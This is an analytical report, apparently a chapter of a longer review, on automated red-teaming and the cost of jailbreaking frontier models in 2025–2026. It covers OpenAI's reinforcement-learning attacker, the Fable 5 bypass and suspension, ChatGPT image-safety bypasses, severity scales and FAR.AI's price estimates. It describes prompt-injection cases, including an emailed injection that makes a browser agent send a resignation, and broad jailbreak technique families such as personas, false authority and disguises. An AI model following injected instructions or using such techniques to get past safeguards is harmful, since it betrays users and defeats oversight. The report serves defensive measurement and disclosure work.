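By then, developers were also using AI systems to devise attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company built for Atlas, its web browser. An agent in Atlas can read pages and emails for a user and then click, type and send messages, so a prompt injection could make it forward private documents or move money.

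OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. Before choosing an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce in response. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again, several times if necessary. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Some of the attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found.

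Each discovery then goes through a cycle:

1. The attacker finds a new class of attack that works.
2. OpenAI trains an updated agent against the attacks that the current one fails to resist.
3. Engineers use records of the attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent.
4. OpenAI sends the new version to users, and the attacker starts on that one.

OpenAI can also feed in techniques it observes in real attacks. By 22 December, it had used this process to train a new agent and release it to all Atlas users. The company published no before-and-after success rates, so it is unclear how much the update achieved.

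OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection for years and compares it to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. It says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, and it advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where they can and to give it narrow tasks. Brave, a rival browser company, had warned that every AI-powered browser is vulnerable to such attacks (Fortune, 2025).

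### Testing against a written policy

A cycle like this repairs only the kinds of failure that the attacker looks for. Most tests in this field use a fixed list of harmful requests, and a company that trains on the list may teach its model to refuse those requests and little else. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, starts instead from a written policy, using the 14 categories of forbidden content that Meta wrote for Llama Guard.

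Their program gives an attacker model the text of one category and asks for thousands of prompts, with no advice on strategy. The target answers each prompt five times, and a prompt counts only if a judge finds all five answers unsafe. A category is "covered" if more than a tenth of the prompts succeed. With *P* categories and a success rate of *r*ₚ in category *p*,

coverage = (1/*P*) Σ [*r*ₚ > 0.1],

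where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The researchers also count the topics among the successful prompts and compare the prompts' perplexity with that of real users' messages. They call this last measure fidelity, and it is higher when the attacks read more like something a customer would type.

| Attacker against Llama 3.1 8B | Coverage | Average success rate | Topics per category | Fidelity |
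|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on its successes | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for variety and fidelity too | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on success alone made the attacks narrower and less natural, as it had in 2024. Training on all the aims lowered the success rate by eight points but increased the number of topics by three quarters. An attacker trained on nine categories also did two to four times better on the five it had not been trained on, so what it learned applied to other subjects too. However, the judge was a single small classifier, and the categories include defamation and unqualified professional advice, so many of these successes would be of little use to anyone planning serious harm.

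Hu and colleagues then simulated the contest between the two sides by training the target to refuse the successful prompts, retraining the attacker against the new target, and repeating both steps. The attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% and then to 39.4%. By the *c*/*p* rule, two rounds of repair raised the cost of a success by only 23%. The success rate of an attacker that wasn't retrained fell proportionally more, from 21.1% to 13.7%.

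### Which side gains more

OpenAI argues that automation favours the defender. Its automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see, and can attack a model before anyone else has access to it. OpenAI also has far more computing power than nearly any outside attacker, and it can retrain the model on the attacks it finds.

The best evidence for this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced the successor to these attackers. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time, so it had to find better attacks as their defences improved. According to Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, this was the largest documented safety training run for a language model. GPT-Red found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6,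 and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI says that the model lost none of its ordinary abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests, the usual drawback of a stricter filter.

That result is far better than what Hu and colleagues got on a small model with two rounds of retraining, so scale and repetition probably matter a great deal. But the 0.05% measures resistance to GPT-Red, which helped to train the model, and a different attacker may use methods that GPT-Red never tried. The defence also covers only the problem it was built for, and outsiders have since reported a universal jailbreak for the same model.

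Repairing most of a model's weaknesses can make an attack much more expensive, despite the usual objection that a defender must close every gap while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a model has 100 separate weaknesses, and the company finds and repairs each with a probability of 95%. The chance that none remains is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the attacker almost certainly has something left to find. But on average only five remain, and if all of them are equally hard to find, a search that used to cost $100 now costs about $2,000. The actual cost depends on whether the attacker searches in the same way as the company. The remaining weaknesses are the ones that the company's program tends to miss, so a similar program will tend to miss them too, while a person with a different approach may find them.

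How much an attacker gains from one success also matters. A weapon maker needs a universal jailbreak, but a thief who plants instructions in emails needs the agent to obey only once. If an injection works once in 2,000 times and reaches a million people's agents, about 500 will obey, unless the company notices the campaign first.

Attackers can use automation to test prompts on other systems first, so the company running the target has little to notice. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on two open models and sent only the best 30 to the real target. They report success on 99.5% of the requests with GPT-4o and 96.0% with Claude 3.5, both old models now. Best-of-N had lower success rates, even with up to 10,000 live tries per request. GPT-Red used a similar approach against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It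 developed its attack on a close simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

Companies could train their own models to refuse to design attacks, as Hagendorff and colleagues recommend. This would slow some people down, but anyone can download Kimi K2.6, which did as well as Claude in the comparison of agents. Small models may be enough for some attacks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, cites attacker models with only a billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models.

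This evidence suggests that automation helps a large developer more than it helps most attackers, as long as the developer controls its model and keeps retraining it. Developers of downloadable models lose that advantage at release, because they cannot repair the copies people already have. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's chatbot is not much better off. It can afford a $116 search, but if the search finds a weakness in the model itself, the firm has to add its own filter or wait for the developer to retrain.

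## June 2026: two reported bypasses and what the patches achieved

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each repaired a widely used product after outsiders reported a way past its safeguards. Anthropic retrained a safety filter for Claude Fable 5 while US export controls kept the model offline, and it says the new filter stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT's image generator, but the researchers who reported the problem said small changes got them past the safeguards again. Neither company published enough information to show how much harder its product became to attack in other ways.

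### A launch with a wide safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to everyone else.

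According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this extra strictness a safety margin. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100, with harmful ones normally scoring above 60. If the filter blocks only scores above 60, a disguise that lowers a harmful request from 65 to 55 gets it through. Lowering the threshold to 30 stops that disguise but also blocks all the ordinary requests that score between 30 and 60. If an attacker finds a trick that gets one of those ordinary requests through, Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak, because the help it unlocks is very unlikely to be harmful.

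Soon after the June events, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
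| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow; any block is a mistake |

When a classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

The first public claim of a jailbreak came almost immediately, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and said that Fable 5 had provided useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information from public sources.

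Anthropic and Pliny disagreed partly over the meaning of "jailbreak" and partly over facts that outsiders could not easily check. Anthropic reserved the word for attacks that get past the classifiers and give real help with something dangerous, while Pliny used it for getting past the refusals. A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote a reply, and Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product within three days of launch.

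### The suspension

The second claim had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its findings. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

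According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about ten that night.

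On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. One reported technique had taken Anthropic's main new product out of service for more than two weeks, a far greater disruption than any in the earlier estimates of what a repair requires.

### How serious was it?

Nobody disputes that the technique worked. The argument was about whether it gave an attacker anything new.

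Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small and relatively old Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. The company concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion because its product was offline and its safeguards were in question.

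Anthropic also showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she agreed with Anthropic. The researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and she thought what the model did with this code was the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders. Moussouris sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she was not simply an outside critic of the government. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities.

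Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that its protections had been so aggressive that people in the field joked about them on launch day. The letter is good evidence that defenders wanted the model back, but weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

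The government published much less. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not meet the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the comparison with weaker models is not relevant, because a hole in Fable 5's safeguards might give users access to abilities that those models lack. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over the use of its models, and CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asking whether security was the real motive.

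Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

Anthropic has the better case about what the paper demonstrated. Its comparison is the most detailed public evidence, and the one outside expert known to have read the paper supports it. But the test material contained flaws that weaker models could also find, so it could not show whether the same technique would have worked on harder tasks. Anthropic also lists writing exploits among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block, so "routine defensive work" is a generous description of the demonstration,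 even if every other model could write the same one.

The closest thing to an independent assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this is a one-line summary from the company under review and includes no test results.

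### What "over 99%" measures

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained another classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

If the technique had always worked before the patch, an attacker who sticks to it now needs more than 100 tries per success, assuming each try is independent. Account-level monitoring could notice the about 99 blocked attempts made along the way. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate such patterns.

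The figure would be more informative if Anthropic had described the test behind it. If 300 attempts all failed, that would support "over 99%" with 95% confidence, but if they all used nearly the same wording, they would be weak evidence that the classifier blocks reworded versions. In the 2024 *Rapid Response* experiments, the share of successful attacks that still worked after the filter was retrained was sixteen times as large for altered attacks as for known ones. Anthropic's new classifier may generalise better than that small filter did, but the company gives no figure for altered versions.

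The percentage also doesn't measure how the patch affects an attacker who can switch techniques. If a hypothetical attacker has a single technique that works once in 1,000 tries, a patch that stops 99% of its successes raises her expected number of tries to 100,000. If she has ten such techniques and picks among them at random, the same patch raises the number from 1,000 to only about 1,110, and it returns to 1,000 once she drops the blocked technique. The same score can therefore mean a hundredfold improvement or almost none, depending on what else she can try. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that other bypasses were at least hard to find. FAR.AI's price test that July, which covered many techniques at once, included the model.

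Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking it, if Anthropic's figure is right, but she was partly right about the harm to defenders. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. On a hypothetical service with ten million harmless coding requests a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would block another 10,000 of them. If 100 people a day tried Amazon's technique, about 99% of the newly blocked requests would still be harmless. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were blocking defenders.

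The switch to Opus 4.8 helps these users, who get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, but it helps attackers in the same way. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the flaws in Amazon's test material, and Anthropic had said in June that publicly available models could do this without any bypass. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 therefore probably did little to stop anyone from getting those particular results. The block does guard against the possibility that the technique would also have worked on problems that only Fable 5 can solve.

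### ChatGPT's images

The second case began with a popular, harmless prompt that people used to make strange pictures with ChatGPT. In early May, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found that a slightly altered version produced graphic images of violence and sexual abuse. Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI that month.

OpenAI at first sent only an automated reply and acted after Mindgard went to the BBC, according to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026). The company then told journalists it had added safeguards against this type of request. The researchers responded that small changes to the prompt could still produce disturbing images, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), which cites the BBC's report.

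Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) covers an earlier, similar case involving sexualised pictures of invented and real people, which the company reported to OpenAI on 28 January and made public on 19 February. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed that problem too, but Mindgard then adjusted its prompt and continued to get concerning images.

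Mindgard suspects that OpenAI responded in June with a simple classifier for the prompt. This is an outsider's guess, but it would explain why rewording worked. OpenAI can stop such an image at two main points. Text classifiers check the request before the system draws anything, and a reasoning model checks the image before the user sees it. The request in this case looked innocent, so a text classifier had little harmful content to detect and could easily learn the wording of the reported prompt instead. Because a violent image looks the same whatever wording produced it, improving the image check should help against prompts that nobody has reported yet, although it may also block more medical, historical or artistic images.

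The evidence is thinner than in the Fable 5 case. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits commercially from alarming results, and its public accounts include no success rates from before or after the repair. If the altered prompt worked half the time in May and once in 200 tries in June, the researchers could truthfully say they had bypassed the safeguards again, even though OpenAI had made success a hundred times rarer.

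Tests of the same prompt on Grok, another company's chatbot, show why success rates matter. Mindgard found on 11 June that the prompt worked on Grok and told its developer, SpaceXAI, the next day. A month later, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reported that the company had received only an automatic response. When reporters tried the prompt for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be right, since a prompt that works once in 50 tries will fail ten times in a row more than 80% of the time.

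Someone who wants a single picture can keep trying with little effort, and one realistic sexual image can harm the person it shows. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make such images of real people. OpenAI released a new image model in September. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's protections as built on the same foundations as the previous model's, with added safeguards for new risks.

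### Deciding which reports matter

A company that received thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks could not investigate each one the way it would investigate Amazon's report. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common method for ranking jailbreaks. It hoped the method would help companies decide which findings to fix first and give governments an agreed standard for when to step in.

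The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools she already has?
- Breadth: on how many kinds of target or task does it work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
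- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level by judgement, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. A score of 0 on the capability gain question ends the process at CJS-0.

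| | Invented minor case | Invented severe case |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak does | Makes a chatbot find an old flaw that every free scanner detects | Makes a chatbot find unknown flaws in many kinds of software and write working attacks |
| Capability gain | 0, so scoring stops | 4, the highest score |
| Breadth | – | Highest score |
| Ease of weaponization | – | Highest score, because one prompt is enough |
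| Discoverability | – | Highest score, because someone has posted it online |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The minor case stays at CJS-0 even if the prompt is famous and works every time. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same output would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

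Other scales give a different order. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a formula published in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*T* + 0.3*D*).

*V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* the share of tested models, *T* the share of subjects on which the technique works, and *D* the danger of the output. Each runs from 0 to 1. A hypothetical technique that works on every model and subject but yields nothing dangerous would score 7. One that yields the most dangerous kind of output, but only on one of 45 models, from one of five vendors, and on one of five subjects, would score 4.1. The CJS scale would put the harmless technique at the bottom. 0DIN's score better reflects how many products need a repair, while Anthropic's better reflects how urgent the repair is.

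Anthropic's emphasis on capability gain also serves its own interests. If its account of Amazon's report is correct, the technique added little or no capability, so the case that led to the scale would rank at or near the bottom. The criterion is still reasonable, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what free tools can already do is a low priority. But the rating then depends on who measures the gain and on which tasks. The discoverability score could also reward researchers who lose patience and publish, which companies most want to discourage, because publishing a finding raises its score and keeping it confidential lowers it.

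### Who may tell whom

Along with the draft scale, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI described its terms in an August essay for AI Frontiers. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but the programme does not pay for reports. Researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

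Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise those terms and consider them an exception. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic lets them reveal little beyond the programme's existence, and they need its consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether they may warn a second company, which could delay repairs because an attack on one company's model often works on another's. Mindgard found its image prompt outside any such agreement, so it could tell SpaceXAI the day after the prompt worked on Grok.

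Other companies may have no suitable channel. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google thinks these problems need long-term work across several fields, and it relies on in-product feedback buttons, which have no place to explain a method. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he too got only an automatic response. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew.

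They slightly overstate the problem when they say that researchers outside the paid programmes have nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for universal biological jailbreaks. But a form alone does not determine how quickly the company must respond or what the researcher may later publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that companies grade reports about their own products, often by secret rules, although each company has an interest in finding that its safeguards held. The two have an interest as well, since both look for jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working weapons jailbreak before the company fixes it would help attackers. They want confidentiality agreements to protect the prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers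 describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and publish how long each repair took. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's existing process, but it works only if AI companies choose to respond.

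The idea of a common scale has since spread beyond Anthropic and its first partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how broadly it applies and how easy it is to use, which closely matches Anthropic's draft. The system is modeled on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. Outsiders can often check a CVSS score because the flaw's description is public, but they will rarely be able to check the score of a serious jailbreak while the method stays secret, so an independent grader is still needed.

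## July to December 2026: putting a price on a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to estimate how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak for each. The estimates ranged from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking holds when the cost formula is changed, but it applies to only one kind of attacker, and other tests from 2026 give quite different impressions of the same companies' models.

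### 1,500 attacks on each model

The attacks came from 67 mostly public techniques that Timm and colleagues had collected. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with a gap to fill. Another 21 add something to the prompt, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Of the rest, 17 disguise the text and six are follow-up messages. Each attack uses one of the first 23, any number of additions, at most one disguise and at most one follow-up, so the 67 techniques give more than a hundred million combinations.

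A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The researchers also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions with little legitimate use, which outside experts reviewed, and the rest state their harmful aim openly. Each combination then went through up to three stages:

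1. It faced eight requests in each domain and went on in any domain where it succeeded on at least four.
2. It faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on half.
3. It faced all 72 requests and counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model. Running every combination on every request would have taken 540,000.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a success, and an attack needed 54 successes on 72 requests. The judge rarely raised false alarms but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If the misses fall at random, an attack that works on all 72 requests will register about 55 successes. In biology the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, so the same attack would register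 about 48 successes and reach 54 only about 8% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The table counts a jailbreak once if it was universal in at least one domain. None of the 697 was universal in biology. The judge may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because the expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI seems to have improved its biology defences in Grok 4.5, while its defences in the other four domains stayed about as weak or got weaker.

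Experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker with similar skill would need to try one or two candidates to find one, instead of about 16. But the expert and the random search mostly succeeded on the same models and domains. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

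The two unbroken models seem to rely on different defences. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before Fable 5 wrote anything. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biological and hacking requests but hardly any of the chemical ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries without a jailbreak.

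### From attempts to dollars

FAR.AI's formula extends the *c*/*p* rule to an attacker who wants a reusable technique, not a single lucky reply:

cost = *c* × *m* × *n* × *d*.

The price of one attempt, *c*, depends on the length of the prompt and reply and on what the company charges. The attacker makes *m* attempts per candidate. She first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A candidate that survives gets a longer test of 103 attempts, enough to distinguish reasonably well between a technique that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The longer test reuses the first eight results, so if a share *s* of candidates survives,

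*m* = 8 + 95*s*.

She works through *n* candidates per success. Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of passing both tests and add up the chances. If the total is 10 for a pool of 1,000, *n* is 1,000 divided by 10, or 100.

The last factor, *d*, corrects for near-duplicates. Two successful candidates overlap by the number of techniques they share, divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any technique common to the whole pool. For *k* equally strong successes with an average overlap of *ρ*, the correction works out as

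*d* = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

Two identical successes give a correction of 2, and 21 successes that overlap by 10% give a correction of 3.

In an invented example, each attempt on a model costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates survive the first test, one candidate in 100 succeeds, and the correction multiplies the price by 3. The attacker averages 12.75 attempts per candidate, or 25.5 cents, so a hundred candidates cost $25.50, which the correction raises to $76.50. If the attacker skipped the first test and gave every candidate all 103 attempts, the price would be $618 with the same correction. FAR.AI's own figures show a similar effect. Skipping the first test raises the price for Grok 4.5 from $102–$206 to $719–$954, depending on the domain.

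The near-duplicate correction is the hardest part of the formula to justify as a cost. If ten of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tests them in random order, finding the first one takes 91 tests on average, however similar the ten are. Similarity does make the result less reliable, because ten versions of one idea may be missing from another attacker's list, and one fix might stop them all. The correction also grows with the number of similar successes, so a larger test of the same model could produce a higher price.

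It is also odd that raising the success rate required of a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated price. Under FAR.AI's statistical rule, confirming a success rate above 60% takes 142 attempts, while confirming one above 90% takes only 25, and needing fewer attempts outweighs the effect of fewer candidates passing. None of these choices changes the order of the models, so the order is much better established than the dollar amounts. At every setting the researchers tried, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two stayed unbroken.

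### Two prices for Grok and a bound for the rest

FAR.AI calculated the $58 for Grok 4.5 by dividing what it spent on the random search by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies it spent about $3,650 in total. The formula instead estimates what an attacker would spend before finding one jailbreak for a particular domain.

| Expected cost of a universal jailbreak | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
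|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

If every find were a separate idea and the tests were identical, the two methods would give similar answers, because total spending divided by finds is another way of writing *c*/*p*. They differ mainly because the average counts each near-duplicate as a separate find and includes any jailbreak that works in at least one domain. If the 63 jailbreaks were nine ideas in seven versions each, FAR.AI would have paid about $400 per idea.

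The gap between the average and the formula's price is widest for cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 per find for them, the lowest of any of Grok's domains, while the formula makes them the most expensive of the four domains that FAR.AI broke. This is probably because the search found many very similar hacking jailbreaks. Anyone quoting a price for Grok therefore has to specify whether it is the average or the formula's price.

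The $14,200 figure, by contrast, is a lower bound. When no candidate succeeds, the chances of success add up to almost zero and the formula gives an infinite price. FAR.AI then replaces the sum with three, because a search with three expected successes would find none only 5% of the time. This amounts to dividing the cost of testing the whole pool by three, so a bound of $14,200 corresponds to a full cost of about $42,500.

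The true price could be just above the bound, or there could be no working jailbreak in the pool at any price. A lucky attacker could spend less, since the bound applies to the average. The bound is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain where no jailbreak was found, including Grok and Gemini on biology, so it can't be used to tell which is strongest. A bigger search that also found nothing would raise the bound even if the model hadn't changed. FAR.AI's claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold compares the bound with the $58 average. The bound is 69 to 139 times the prices the formula gives for Grok.

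### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI tested only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running a new search for every request would have made the test far too expensive. They think such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Excluding them is sensible for a tester comparing thousands of attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works.

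The UK AI Security Institute's adaptive searches of February 2026 cost only $330 and $210 in queries. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of $14,200, because those searches adapted after each block, while FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same whatever the model replied. The searches also ran against earlier systems, and the query costs left out development labour and account bans. A lower bound on the cost of random static attacks doesn't apply to better methods, as the later universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks confirms.

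The price also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. If she needed 40 hours to build similar ones and valued her time at $50 an hour, the hypothetical $76.50 jailbreak would cost $2,076.50. The next one would cost $76.50 again, so labour adds less per jailbreak for a group that attacks many models than for a person who wants only one. Bans would raise the cost for both. Timm and colleagues say other attackers can use their figures to compare relative difficulty, but not as absolute prices.

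The test also contains no harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused every question would get the best possible result. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests at launch. In August, after FAR.AI's test, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change may have reduced safety only slightly if most of the removed blocks had stopped only harmless questions, but the July bound isn't enough to tell. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that addresses this problem by rewarding a model both for refusing harmful requests under attack and for answering harmless ones.

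### Counting computation and calls

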